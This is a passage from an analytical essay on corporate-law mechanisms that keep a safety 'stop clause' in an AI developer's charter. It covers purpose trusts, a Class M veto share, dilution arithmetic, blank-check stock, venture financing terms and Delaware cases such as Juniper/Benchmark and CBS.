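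Lu also warned of "trustee capture", in which the people whom trustees oversee end up controlling them. Lu's example was OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. A veto holder is somewhat less exposed to this than a board, because it only has to withhold consent, not keep the company running. But employees could also threaten to leave over a stop clause.

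### The Patagonia Purpose Trust

The outdoor clothing company Patagonia is the best-known American business controlled by a purpose trust. In *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022), Patagonia announced that the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, had given up all its stock. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, 2% of the total. The nonvoting 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's dividends on environmental causes. Patagonia had also considered making a nonprofit foundation its controlling owner, according to Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

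The trust has 100% of the votes and can elect the board. Fortune (2022) reported that it also approves changes to the company's charter, the power Class M would have over a stop clause. According to Fast Company Middle East, the trust can remove a chief executive who abuses the arrangement if the board fails to. An independent "Protector" monitors the trust and enforces its purpose. The company says the trust can never sell its stock and has no individual beneficiaries, so nobody has a financial reason to abandon its purpose.

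Patagonia's ownership structure shows that a purpose trust can hold the decisive votes in a large company while owning very little of its value. It is weaker evidence that those votes are independent of the founder. In an FAQ quoted by Fortune (2022), Patagonia said the Chouinard family would guide the trust, "electing and overseeing its leadership". Patagonia also has no outside investors pressing the trust to change course, since a friendly nonprofit owns the rest of the company. The trustees of an AI developer that needs billions of dollars from investors would face much more pressure.

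Outsiders also know little about how the trust works. Lu could not determine exactly who the trustees were, how the trust would choose their successors, or which state's law governed it. Many states keep no public record of trusts. Fifty by Fifty (2022), an employee-ownership initiative, could write only that the trust "presumably controls" Patagonia's board. The trust agreement may contain excellent protections, but the public cannot check them.

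### How a trust agreement can undo the charter

An AI developer with an unpublished trust agreement would ask for the same kind of faith. Suppose its charter contains the stop clause and every protection in the specimen Class M terms. A purpose trust holds the share, and its purpose is to preserve the clause. But the trust agreement lets the trustees and the company's board amend it together, and they change the purpose to "supporting the company's long-term success". The trustees then consent to deleting the stop clause, and the company's stockholders approve the deletion by an ordinary majority. The company has followed its charter, and the public learns of the change to the trust only if someone announces it.

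An agreement can allow the same result less directly. It might let the company remove trustees without giving a reason, or let the trustees end the trust and return the share to the company. It might also let a large majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

Deleting the amendment power from the agreement may not prevent later changes, because Delaware's trust law has general procedures for changing a trust by consent, in sections 3338 and 3342. These ordinarily require the agreement of the beneficiaries. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so section 3556 lets the parties use the procedures without them and instead requires the consent of every serving enforcer. If the company created the trust and is its only enforcer, the company and the trustees could probably rewrite it. The parties can prevent this in the agreement by excluding both procedures or by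 naming an independent enforcer. The rules may also change. Delaware's Trust Act 2025 made several modifications to section 3556, according to Northern Trust.

The charter can add some protection of its own. An invented addition to the Class M terms might read:

> The Class M holder's consent is valid only if the holder's governing documents have been publicly available in full, and have remained unamended, for the preceding twelve months. A consent that is invalid for this reason does not make the Class M share vacant.

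The enforcer and the public would then have a year to object before a rewritten trust could consent to anything. Without the second sentence, the company might amend the trust to trigger the 90% vote that the specimen terms allow during a vacancy. But even a harmless amendment to the trust would delay useful corrections to the stop clause for a year.

Anyone who wants to know how much a veto is worth should therefore ask for the full trust agreement, along with any separate contracts between the trust and the company. The most important terms are:

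- the exact purpose, and whether it mentions the stop clause;
- who can amend or end the trust, and whether they need the consent of an independent enforcer;
- who appoints and removes the trustees, and how long they serve;
- who the enforcer is, who can replace them, and whether anyone else can sue;
- whether the trustees can transfer the share, and who would get it if the trust ended;
- who pays the trustees and their lawyers, and whether the payer can stop;
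- what information the company has to give the trustees, and what it may withhold.

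## Protecting the votes against new share issuances

Even a trustee with the right duties can lose the power to protect a stop clause if the company issues enough new stock. AI developers raise money often, and each sale of voting stock reduces the percentage of votes held by everyone who does not buy some, which is called dilution. Ganor (2014) distinguishes between losing votes and losing value. If a company sells stock at a fair price, its existing stockholders lose votes but not money, because they own a smaller part of a more valuable company. A fair price therefore does not help a foundation that owns stock only to keep a stop clause in place.

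### When a blocking minority shrinks

Suppose a charter requires 85% of the outstanding votes to remove the stop clause, and a foundation owns 20%. The foundation can block removal because everyone else has only 80%. The company then raises money twice, each time selling new stock that carries 20% of the votes after the sale. If the foundation buys none of it, its share of the votes falls to 16% and then 12.8%. The other holders then have 87.2% and can remove the clause.

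In general, a holder who starts with a fraction *s* of the votes and buys nothing in *n* rounds, each selling a fraction *d* of the votes as counted after the sale, is left with:

*s* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If removal requires at least a fraction *T* of the votes, the holder can block it only while their diluted share is greater than 1 − *T*. In the example, their share falls to 0.20 × 0.8² = 0.128, which is less than 0.15, so they can no longer block removal. If the rounds differ in size, the holder's share is multiplied by a different (1 − *d*) for each round.

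The same formula gives the share a holder needs at the start to keep blocking removal after several rounds of this size:

| Rounds | 80% required | 85% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 25.0% | More than 18.8% | More than 12.5% |
| 2 | More than 31.3% | More than 23.4% | More than 15.6% |
| 3 | More than 39.1% | More than 29.3% | More than 19.5% |
| 5 | More than 61.0% | More than 45.8% | More than 30.5% |

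A board can cause much of this dilution by itself, because section 161 in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets it issue shares up to the authorized number. If a company has 100 million shares outstanding and 250 million authorized, all with one vote each, its board could cut a 20% holder's share of the votes to 8% by issuing the rest to others, without asking the stockholders.

To issue more shares than its charter authorizes, the company has to amend the charter. A listed company usually needs only a majority of the votes cast, so if holders of 70 million of its 100 million votes take part, just over 35 million votes are enough. The charter can expressly require more. Richards, Layton & Finger give the example of a two-thirds vote of the outstanding stock for any change in the authorized number. A charter could instead require the same 85% vote that it requires for removing the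 stop clause. The foundation could then block the authorization of more voting stock as long as it held more than 15% of the votes, but it would also have a veto over much of the company's fundraising.

A preemptive right is less intrusive. It lets a stockholder buy enough of each new issue to keep the same percentage, but Delaware stockholders have this right only if the charter or a contract grants it. Exercising it is also expensive. If the company raised $10 billion in one round, the foundation would have to pay $2 billion to stay at 20%. The charter could instead require the company to sell only nonvoting stock to new investors, though investors who want influence might pay less for it or refuse to buy.

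Another defense is to apply the threshold to a single class of stock. The charter could require the approval of 85% of Class B, a class that only the founders and the foundation own, and forbid the company to issue more of it. Selling Class A stock would then not affect the vote. But Class B might come to represent a tiny part of the company and end up in very few hands. At the data analytics company Palantir, for example, most transfers of a Class B share convert it into a Class A share, according to Palantir's *Description of Capital Stock*. If the founders of the AI developer sold their stock under a similar rule, the foundation might eventually be the only Class B holder. That would be good for the stop clause, but investors might object to giving one small stockholder the final say.

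### When the company issues more veto stock

A company can defeat a class veto by selling more shares of that class, though not by selling other stock. Suppose the charter authorizes 1,000 shares of veto stock, a trustee holds all 100 outstanding shares, and the class gives its consent by majority vote. If the board sells 101 of the unissued shares to a friendly investor, that investor has 101 of the 201 votes and can consent to deleting the stop clause without the trustee's agreement.

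The simplest defense is to authorize no more shares than the trustee will hold, as the specimen Class M terms do by authorizing only one. This has little downside, although the company would have to amend its charter if it later wanted to give veto stock to a second trustee. The trustee would normally have a vote on that amendment, because section 242(b)(2) gives a class a separate vote on any change in its number of authorized shares.

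However, a charter can opt out of this class vote, so that a majority of all the voting stock can raise the number of authorized shares. Under the Delaware Code, a company can include the opt-out in its original charter, in the amendment that creates the class, or in any amendment it adopts before issuing shares of the class. After that, it needs the approval of a majority of the class. A trustee who already holds the veto stock can therefore block a new opt-out, but not one that was in the charter when the trustee accepted the stock.

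Opt-out clauses are easy to overlook because they can cover every class at once. The one in Palantir's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2022) applies to all its common and preferred stock, including Class F, a special class that protects the founders' control. Palantir protects Class F with a separate clause, which forbids the company to issue more Class F shares without the approval of a majority of Class F. The stockholders could therefore authorize more Class F shares over the founders' objection, but the company could not issue them.

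An AI developer could copy that clause or exclude the veto stock from the opt-out. The second option is simpler and barely restricts the company. Having no opt-out would restrict it more, because the holders of each class of ordinary stock could then block an increase in the number of shares in their class, even when the company urgently needed money.

### When the board creates a competing class

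Many charters authorize blank-check preferred stock, which lets the board create new series of preferred stock and set their terms by resolution. Under section 151(g), the board files the terms with the state in a certificate of designations, which amends the charter without a stockholder vote.

The board can use this power to create far more votes than the number of authorized shares suggests. Suppose a company has 100 million common shares with one vote each, and the foundation owns 20 million. The board issues one million preferred shares with 100 votes each to an investor. The share count rises by only 1%, but the foundation's voting power falls from 20% to 10%.

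Blank-check stock can also weaken a class veto that nobody can outvote. If Class M can elect one of five directors and veto changes to the stop clause, the board could create a series that elects six more directors, leaving Class M with one of eleven. A new series might even have the power to waive the stop clause on the company's behalf. A veto over amendments "approved by stockholders" would not prevent this, because a certificate of designations needs no stockholder approval.

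The statutory class vote is unlikely to help, since the common stockholders in the Office Mart case did not get one when new preferred stock diluted them. The charter therefore needs its own restriction, such as this invented addition to the Class M terms:

> Without the Class M holder's prior written consent, the Corporation shall not create or issue, by board resolution or otherwise, any stock that has more than one vote per share, elects directors as a separate class, or has any right to approve, waive or change the Stop Clause.

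Palantir's restriction is broader, barring its board from creating or issuing any series of preferred stock without the approval of a majority of Class F. At an AI developer, such a rule would involve the veto holder in nearly every private financing round, because venture investors usually receive a new series each time. The holder could delay urgently needed money or demand something in return for agreeing. The narrower term leaves the company free to issue preferred stock with ordinary votes and financial privileges, but investors who expect to elect a director would still need the holder's consent.

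### Votes fixed as a percentage

A charter can also give a class a fixed percentage of the total vote, however much other stock the company issues. The number of votes per share then changes automatically. If the other stock has *O* votes and the class should have a fraction *p* of the total, the class needs this many votes:

*O* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A class with 50.1% of the votes has a multiplier of 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004. If all other stock has 1,000 million votes, the class has about 1,004 million. If the company then issues stock with another 200 million votes, the class's votes rise to about 1,205 million, and it keeps its 50.1% without anyone buying or issuing more shares of the class.

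Palantir adopted a version of this before it listed its shares in 2020. A voting trust holds its 1,005,000 Class F shares for the three founders, Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel. These shares generally add enough votes to those from the founders' other stock to bring their combined share to 49.999999% of the total.

At a special meeting in December 2022, Palantir's Class A and Class B stock had 2,977,943,472 votes. The founders and their affiliates held 1,037,423,741 of these, and everyone else held 1,940,519,731. The formula gave Class F another 903,095,912 votes, or about 899 per share. The proposal needed a majority of the outstanding votes, so if the founders had all voted against it, the other stockholders could have passed it with only 38 votes to spare. By April 2026, the number of Class A shares had grown by 16%, according to figures from Palantir (2026), but the number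 of Class F shares was the same, and the company had no need to issue more.

The founders can also sell most of their other stock without losing this power. They keep it as long as they and certain affiliates together own at least 100 million shares or rights to shares, subject to adjustments. They had about 502 million in August 2020, so they could have sold roughly 80% of their holdings and kept the same percentage of the votes. This helps founders who want control but is worse for other investors, because the people making the decisions may have less and less money at stake.

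Courts have not resolved whether fixed-percentage stock is valid. Section 151(a) lets a class's voting powers depend on facts outside the charter, and the number of other votes seems to be such a fact. A stockholder sued Palantir in 2021, arguing that Class F violated several sections of the DGCL, but the parties settled before the court ruled on this. Palantir agreed to have an independent firm check the count of the founders' shares before stockholder meetings, and to require 55% of the votes for certain transactions that would transfer control of the company.

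If a trust's only job were to protect a stop clause, giving it 50.1% of all votes would be excessive because it could also decide director elections. The charter could instead give it 20% of the votes on changes to the clause and none on other matters. If removing the clause required 85% of the votes, the trust could always block removal, but the single Class M share provides the same veto without the need to set percentages.

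A fixed percentage of the votes is more useful if the founders do not want one trustee to decide alone. If the trust held 10% of the votes and removing the safety clause required 85%, the trust could block removal only if holders of just over 5% joined it. The formula has to count every kind of voting stock, as Palantir's does. If it counted only common stock, the company could dilute the trust's votes by issuing voting preferred stock.

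### How courts review issuances that shift control

If the charter does not prevent a dilutive issuance, the holder can ask a court to undo it. Directors can breach their duties by issuing stock for an improper purpose, even if the DGCL and the charter allow the issuance. Proving the purpose is difficult, especially when the company also needed money.

The evidence was unusually strong in a 1967 fight over Lunkenheimer, a valve manufacturer. Condec, the parent company of a competitor, had arranged to buy enough shares to own about 51% of Lunkenheimer. Lunkenheimer's board preferred a sale to U.S. Industries and issued 75,000 new shares to a U.S. Industries subsidiary, which would have cut Condec's stake to about 43%. In exchange, Lunkenheimer received an equal number of U.S. Industries shares and no cash.

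In *Condec Corporation v. Lunkenheimer Company*, the court canceled all 75,000 new shares after concluding that their primary purpose was to keep control from Condec (Marvel, 1967). Lunkenheimer said it needed the shares to stay in existence for tax and legal reasons after selling its business, but Marvel replied that far fewer would have been enough. Marvel also noted that a company may issue stock to cover a deficit even if its directors take the opportunity to strengthen their own position. An AI developer that sold voting stock for billions of dollars to pay for computing power would have a much better defense than Lunkenheimer did.

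In 2018 the directors of CBS, the television company, openly tried to dilute the votes of its controlling stockholder, National Amusements. Shari Redstone controlled National Amusements, which had about 80% of the votes at CBS but only about 10% of the economic stake. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which she also controlled. A committee of independent directors opposed the merger and proposed paying all stockholders a dividend in voting stock. This would have reduced National Amusements to 17% of the votes without changing anyone's economic share.

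CBS asked the Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from interfering before the board could vote on the dividend. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had changed the bylaws to require 90% of the directors to approve any dividend. Three of the fourteen directors were its nominees, so they could block the dividend if the bylaw was valid.

Bouchard (2018), in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*, refused the temporary order CBS requested. CBS had to show a colorable claim, imminent and irreparable harm, and that it would suffer more without the order than National Amusements would with it. Bouchard found the claim colorable, but thought the court could repair any harm later. Earlier cases also supported a controlling stockholder's right to act first to protect its control. In one, the court had criticized directors for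 hiding from a controller their plan to issue preferred stock that would eliminate his majority.

Bouchard did not decide whether the dividend itself would have been lawful. He acknowledged another line of cases suggesting that a board might be allowed to dilute a controller who was about to exploit the other stockholders. The parties later settled, according to *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*, a note by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, a law firm that represented CBS. The dispute offers limited reassurance to the holder of a stop-clause veto, because National Amusements could change the bylaws and replace directors, whereas a foundation with 20% of the votes could do neither by itself. But a board would have a weaker reason to dilute a foundation that merely refuses to delete a clause, which would not be exploiting anyone as CBS accused Redstone of doing.

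The most important recent case shows that a board can sometimes deliberately dilute a stockholder and win in court. UIP, a real estate services company, had two equal owners, Steven Schwat and Marion Coster. They could not agree on new directors, so Coster asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. The board then sold a one-third interest to Peter Bonnell, a longtime employee, for $41,289.67. Midpage's *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* explains that the sale reduced Coster's stake from 50% to 33% and removed the reason for appointing a custodian.

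In 2023, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Developments in Delaware Law* (2024) describes the decision as setting a unified standard for board action that interferes with elections or voting rights in contests for control. A court first asks whether the board faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and acted from proper motives, not selfish or disloyal ones. It then asks whether the response was reasonable in relation to the threat and left stockholders able to vote freely and effectively. UIP's board passed this test, partly because a custodian could have endangered contracts the company depended on.

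This standard might not apply to an ordinary financing round that happened to dilute the defenders of a stop clause. If it did, the outcome would depend heavily on the company's finances. A developer about to run out of money could point to a serious threat, and a court would probably accept a sale of voting stock to the only available investor. A company with billions in the bank would have much more trouble defending the sale of a small block of high-vote stock to an ally the week before a vote on the clause, especially if another investor had offered the same amount for nonvoting stock.

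## What happens to the clause in a new financing round

A private company usually has to amend its charter before it can sell a new series of preferred stock. Each round therefore gives investors a chance to ask the company to remove a stop clause while it wants their money.

### Why each round reopens the charter

A new series has its own price, its own place in line if the company is sold, and often its own seat on the board. The charter has to state these terms. A board with blank-check authority could add them by resolution, but the National Venture Capital Association's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* calls such authority unusual in venture-backed companies. The association is an American trade group whose model documents are commonly the starting point for US venture financings, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the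 Model Legal Documents* (2025).

Companies usually replace the whole charter instead of editing it. In the model charter, the board resolves that the charter "be amended and restated in its entirety", and a complete new text follows. A stop clause survives only if someone copies it into that text. Stockholders approve the document as a whole, so deleting the clause requires no separate vote. If the clause has no special protection, the usual majority can remove it along with dozens of routine changes.

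Under NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), the company must file the restated charter on or before the first closing, when the investors pay and receive their shares. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* also places the filing immediately before the closing. The agreed charter is an exhibit to the purchase agreement, so an investor who wants to remove the clause can insist on an exhibit that omits it. The parties usually sign and close on the same day, and until then any of them can back out.

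Filing the new charter before the investors pay is risky for a veto holder who has agreed to the clause's removal. If an investor then fails to pay, the company has lost both the clause and the money. The holder of the hypothetical Class M share should therefore not release its signed consent until the investors have put their money in escrow.

Investors can also pay in stages. The NVCA added terms for this to its model documents in October 2025, including payments that depend on milestones, and an investor could make deleting the stop clause one of them. The company might accept the first payment, hire staff and order computers, and face the demand only when it could no longer easily do without the second payment. Similarly, investors made some of OpenAI's funding in 2024 and 2025 depend on a change in the company's structure.

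### Which terms reach a veto holder who never signed

A charter binds every stockholder, including those who voted against it, while a contract generally binds only the people who sign it. The NVCA model documents put the protective provisions and the terms for converting preferred stock in the charter, and the duties to vote a certain way in a separate agreement.

Under the protective provisions, the company needs the consent of the "Requisite Holders", the holders of an agreed percentage of the preferred stock, to amend the charter, issue stock that ranks equal to or above theirs, merge, or borrow more than a set amount. These provisions cannot override Class M, because they add a required consent without removing any other.

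Existing preferred holders can make it harder for the company to keep its stop clause. Suppose a new investor offers $10 billion and accepts the clause. Existing holders who want it removed could refuse to approve the new stock, and could also block a loan that would give the company time to look for other funding. The law limits this tactic somewhat. In 2018 the Delaware Court of Chancery held an investor in the software company Basho Technologies liable for using its consent rights to cut off other funding and then imposing a round on its own terms. But Delaware narrowed its definition of a controlling stockholder in 2025, which may make such claims harder to win.

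Mandatory conversion can eliminate a veto that belongs to preferred stock. Under the NVCA charter, a sufficiently large public offering triggers conversion, and the Requisite Holders can also trigger it at any time. The company does not have to notify the other holders beforehand.

A consent right may not prevent a forced conversion of the holder's stock. The drafters' notes describe a 2012 case about the snack company Mary's Gone Crackers. One investor's series had a right to consent to actions that would "alter or change" its rights, but the court still let a majority of the preferred holders convert everyone's stock. In a case about the video equipment company Omneon, a Delaware court similarly held that the charter converted some investors' preferred stock to common before a merger could entitle them to a preferred payout. The specimen Class M terms avoid this problem by forbidding conversion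 without the holder's consent.

A pay-to-play term penalizes preferred holders who do not invest in a later round. In the model charter, the company gives each holder at least ten days' notice and a chance to buy a proportional part of the stock set aside for preferred holders. Those who buy too little have some or all of their preferred stock converted to common. If the company set aside all of a $10 billion round and a foundation owned 5% of the preferred stock, the foundation would have to invest $500 million to avoid conversion. A trust with one preferred share would need to invest very little, but it could still lose its veto by missing the deadline. The Requisite Holders can exempt a round, so investors hostile to the safety clause might be able to choose when the pay-to-play term applies. Gibson Dunn's *The Latest Pay-to-Play Non-Circumvention Provisions in the NVCA Model Documents*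 reproduces a newer version that also suspends voluntary conversion during such a round.

Stockholders who sign NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025) agree how they will vote on directors, on authorizing more common stock and, optionally, on a sale of the company. The sale provision, called a drag-along, requires every signatory to vote for a sale that the agreed majorities approve and, in one version, for any charter amendment the sale requires. If a signatory refuses or does nothing for five business days, someone else can vote its shares.

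A drag-along does not bind a Class M holder who never signed the agreement. It also does not cover an ordinary financing round, because the agreement defines a sale as either a purchase of more than half the votes from existing stockholders or a transaction that the charter treats like a liquidation, and selling new stock to raise money is normally neither.

The trustee might still have to sign the agreement. Anyone who buys new preferred stock or acquires shares that the agreement already covers must sign it. If a founder had signed and then transferred covered shares to a trust, the trustee would therefore have to sign too. The company must also get signatures from anyone else it agrees to issue stock to, although the parties can limit this to people who would hold at least 1%.

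Even then, the duties apply only to stock that can vote for directors, so they don't cover a Class M share that carries only a veto. If the share could also elect one director, the agreement would cover it, and the trustee might have to vote for a sale that ended the stop clause. The simplest solution is an express exemption for Class M. Signatories also promise not to put their shares into a voting trust for any matter the agreement covers.

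### How a new round overrode earlier investors at Juniper

Juniper Financial, a credit card company, used a merger to get around its earlier investors' votes. The venture firm Benchmark invested $25 million in 2000, and the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) invested $145 million in 2001. CIBC received a majority of the votes and the right to choose six of the eleven directors. The charter gave the earlier investors a class vote before Juniper authorized or issued any stock senior to theirs, and gave each series a vote on any material adverse change to its rights. CIBC could waive these votes unless doing so would diminish the earlier investors' "financial or economic rights".

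By 2002 Juniper needed money again, and only CIBC was willing to invest. It offered $50 million for new senior stock. A charter amendment to authorize the stock would have given the earlier investors a chance to block it, so Juniper set up a subsidiary to merge into itself. Juniper would survive the merger with a new charter, and the earlier investors would receive new, weaker shares. Their combined claim in a liquidation would fall from about $115 million to $15 million, and their stake from about 29% to 7% after the financing.

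Benchmark asked the Court of Chancery for a preliminary injunction to stop the merger. It had to show that it had a reasonable probability of winning its case, that the merger would cause irreparable harm, and that an injunction would not do more harm than it prevented. Noble (2002) refused the injunction in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* on 15 July, a day before the merger was due.

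Noble concluded that Benchmark had not shown the first of these, because its voting rights did not clearly cover mergers. The Delaware Supreme Court had told drafters which words to use in 1998, before Juniper adopted this charter. Another part of the same article restricted some mergers, which suggested that the drafters had left mergers out elsewhere on purpose.

Noble held that the separate sale of new stock after the merger did require a class vote. But CIBC could waive that vote unless the exception for "financial or economic rights" applied. Noble found the exception ambiguous and leaned toward a narrow reading, relying on the 1942 decision that new senior stock can burden older stock without changing its rights. The ambiguity counted against Benchmark because Benchmark was relying on the exception.

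Without new money, Juniper expected to miss its regulators' capital standard by the end of July. If it then went into liquidation, Benchmark would get almost nothing. Benchmark suggested that CIBC would rescue Juniper anyway to protect its $145 million. Noble thought this speculation was reasonable, but CIBC said it would not improve its offer, and Benchmark had no other investor to propose. Noble decided that stopping the financing risked more harm than overriding the vote. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2003.

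Lawyers still say that investors who lose their protections this way have been "Benchmarked", as Business Law Today explains. The NVCA's model charter now covers actions taken "directly or indirectly" by merger, conversion, waiver and several other means. The specimen Class M terms cover much the same actions, so their holder would have a stronger case than Benchmark did.

A court might still hesitate to stop a rescue. The NVCA's notes describe a 2010 case in which the energy technology company ION Geophysical had issued debt in violation of a preferred holder's consent right. The court declined to cancel the debt, because money could compensate the holder and cancellation might make the company insolvent. The holder of a Class M share has a stronger case on this point, because the share has no economic value and money could not sensibly compensate its holder. The model charter offers wording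 that makes any unapproved act "null and void ab initio", meaning void from the start. According to the notes, later courts have refused to weigh the harms in this way when the parties had agreed to such wording.

### The price of keeping the clause

Most investors who dislike a stop clause would accept it at a low enough share price. Suppose an AI developer has 900 million shares and wants to raise $10 billion. Its pre-money valuation, which is what investors think the company is worth before the new money, is $90 billion if it deletes the clause and $60 billion if it keeps the clause.

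| | Clause deleted | Clause kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $90 billion | $60 billion |
| Price per share | $100 | $66.67 |
| New shares | 100 million | 150 million |
| New investors' stake | 10% | 14.3% |
| Existing holders' stake | 90% | 85.7% |

The company receives $10 billion with or without the clause. If it keeps the clause, its existing shareholders together give up another 4.3 percentage points of ownership, so someone who owned 10% before the round would own about 8.6% afterward instead of 9%.

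How much the existing holders lose depends on whether the investors are right about the clause. If it does reduce the company's value by a third, the holders' stock is worth $60 billion instead of $90 billion, and that $30 billion loss is a much stronger reason to delete the clause than the dilution is. If the investors are too pessimistic, perhaps because the conditions for stopping never arise, the holders lose only through the extra dilution. For example, if the company turned out to be worth $100 billion with or without the clause, their combined stake would be worth about $85.7 billion instead of $90 billion, a loss of about $4.3 billion.

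The lower price can also cause a foundation to lose its blocking minority. Suppose the foundation has 17% of the votes, each new share carries one vote, and removing the clause requires 85%, so the foundation needs more than 15% to block removal. A sale at the higher price would leave it with 15.3%, but a sale at the lower price would leave it with 14.6%. The company would have accepted less per share to keep the clause, yet made the clause easier to delete in the next round. A Class M veto avoids this problem because it does not depend on the number of other shares.

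### When a veto holder can refuse

Whether the company can afford to refuse an investor's demand to remove the clause depends mainly on its cash and its other offers. Suppose the company spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. In the first column below, several investors compete and at least one offers the $60 billion valuation with the clause in place. In the second, the only investor demands that the company remove the clause.

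| Cash left | Several investors | One investor |
|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | The company can take the offer or wait for a better one | The company can say no and spend two years looking for others |
| $6 billion | The company can take the offer | The company must quickly cut its spending, borrow or find someone else |
| $1 billion | The company can take the offer if the investor is ready to close | The company may fail unless the investor gives way |

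Competition between investors also affects the price. If a rival thought the company was worth $75 billion with the clause, dilution would be 11.8%, not much more than the 10% without it. A lone investor might accept the clause only at $30 billion, making dilution 25%. But rivals don't help much if they all insist on removing the clause, or if existing investors can use their protective provisions to block them.

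The hardest case is in the bottom right of the table and resembles Juniper's position in July 2002. Even there, the investor may be bluffing. If the veto holder refuses to change the clause, an investor who would still profit with it in place has a reason to invest anyway. An investor who already has billions in the company has even more reason, since that money would also be at risk.

The veto holder has to estimate the probability *q* that the investor would pay anyway. Suppose it gives a score of *K* to the company getting the money and keeping the clause, *D* to getting the money and deleting the clause, and *F* to the company failing. If *K* is the highest of the three, the holder should refuse when:

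*q* > (*D* − *F*) ÷ (*K* − *F*)

If the holder scores keeping the clause and getting the investment at 100, deleting the clause to get the investment at 60, and a failed round at 0, it should refuse deletion only if it thinks the investor is more than 60% likely to pay anyway. If it scores a failed round at 40, the threshold falls to one third. If it considers deletion no better than a failed round, it should always refuse.

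Giving a purpose trust a narrow purpose may discourage investors from demanding that the stop clause be removed. Trustees whose only duty is to preserve the clause have little reason to delete it, even to save the company. An investor who had read the trust agreement would know this and might not bother to ask. Trustees with a broad duty to help the company benefit humanity have more reason to agree to removal, which gives investors more reason to demand it. The disadvantage of a narrow purpose is that the trustees may let the company collapse if the investor does walk away.

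The company's collapse would not necessarily make anyone safer. Creditors might sell its models and computers to a rival with no stop clause, and a bankruptcy court might allow the sale despite the restriction in the specimen Class M terms. The holder could instead agree to a narrower change, such as replacing an evaluator the investor distrusts, or support a loan to fund a few more months of searching.

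### Directors' duties when the only offer requires removal

If the only offer requires deleting the clause, the directors can decide whether to propose the amendment and ask for Class M's consent, but they cannot validly file the new charter without it.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. They should find out how long the cash will last and whether another investor, a loan or spending cuts could replace the offer. If they inform themselves properly and act in good faith without a personal interest, courts generally defer to them under the business judgment rule, but a court would not defer to a knowing violation of the stop clause. Directors do not have to accept an offer merely because it is the only one, though they will need good reasons if they let the company fail while its stock still has value.

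Courts look more closely when directors have a stake in the outcome. FindLaw's *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* reproduces the ruling on the sale of Trados, a translation software company whose venture investors held preferred stock and had representatives on the board. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million, all of which went to the preferred holders and management, leaving nothing for the common stockholders. In 2013 Laster found that the directors had not followed a fair process but upheld the sale because the common stock had been worthless before it.

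An investor's nominees on an AI developer's board might face similar scrutiny if they recommended deleting the clause to suit that investor. Stockholders can generally use their consent rights in their own interest, according to the NVCA notes, so the Class M holder could refuse a deal that the directors had good reason to recommend.

Delaware law may also encourage directors to favor deletion. In *A Theory of Preferred Stock*, Bratton and Wachter (2013) argued that the law had tilted toward maximizing the value of common stock and relying on independent directors to settle disputes over preferred stock. They objected that this disrupted the bargains venture investors had made. An independent director who followed that approach would have a reason to delete a clause that seemed to cost the common stockholders billions.

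PBC status gives directors more freedom to keep the clause. Their duty to balance lets them choose the $60 billion valuation on the ground that the clause makes the public safer, whereas an ordinary board would have to defend the same choice as good for stockholders, at least in the long run. But a PBC's directors could also decide that a bankrupt company would do the public no good and recommend deleting the clause. Section 365 of the DGCL protects either decision if it is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it.

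Few people can challenge how a PBC's directors strike this balance. Under Section 367, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The holder of a single Class M share would not qualify alone, but could still sue to enforce its veto.

### The public offering and the listing rules

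An initial public offering (IPO) is usually the last round in which investors renegotiate the whole charter. Once the preferred stock converts to common, its holders lose their protective provisions, and the company normally adopts a new charter suited to a listed company.

The NVCA voting agreement also ends when a company completes its IPO. If founders and early investors had promised in it to vote against deleting the stop clause, that promise would expire too, unless they had also put it in a separate contract. Class M survives as long as it is not preferred stock and the new charter repeats its terms. Its holder can insist on this, but the banks selling the shares may object that the clause will lower the price. The company is probably in a better position than in a rescue, since a company healthy enough to go public can often postpone the offering or raise money privately.

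A company that wants a veto class should create it before listing. Nasdaq's Rule 5640 and section 313.00 of the New York Stock Exchange's Listed Company Manual prohibit a company from disparately reducing or restricting the voting rights of its existing public stockholders. Their examples include issuing a new class of stock with more votes per share than the existing common stock, and capping the votes of large holders. A company can generally keep unequal voting rights it adopted before its IPO, because public investors knew about them when they bought their shares.

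The exchanges' policy goes back to a 1988 Securities and Exchange Commission rule. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1990 because it exceeded the agency's powers, and the exchanges later adopted similar rules.

It is unclear whether these rules would prevent a listed company from creating Class M. The company could argue that every public share would keep the same vote and that Class M would only add a second consent on one subject. But public stockholders, who could previously approve the clause's deletion by majority vote, would now also need the Class M holder's consent. An exchange might see that as restricting their votes. Because it can delist a company that breaks the rules, the company should ask the exchange first.

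Raising the voting threshold for deleting the clause to 80% would be less likely to violate the rules, because it would apply equally to every voting share. The rules are unlikely to stop a listed company from abolishing Class M with its holder's consent, since this would increase the public stockholders' power, so a veto class is easier to remove after an IPO than to add.

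## OpenAI: funding tied to a change of structure, 2024 to 2025

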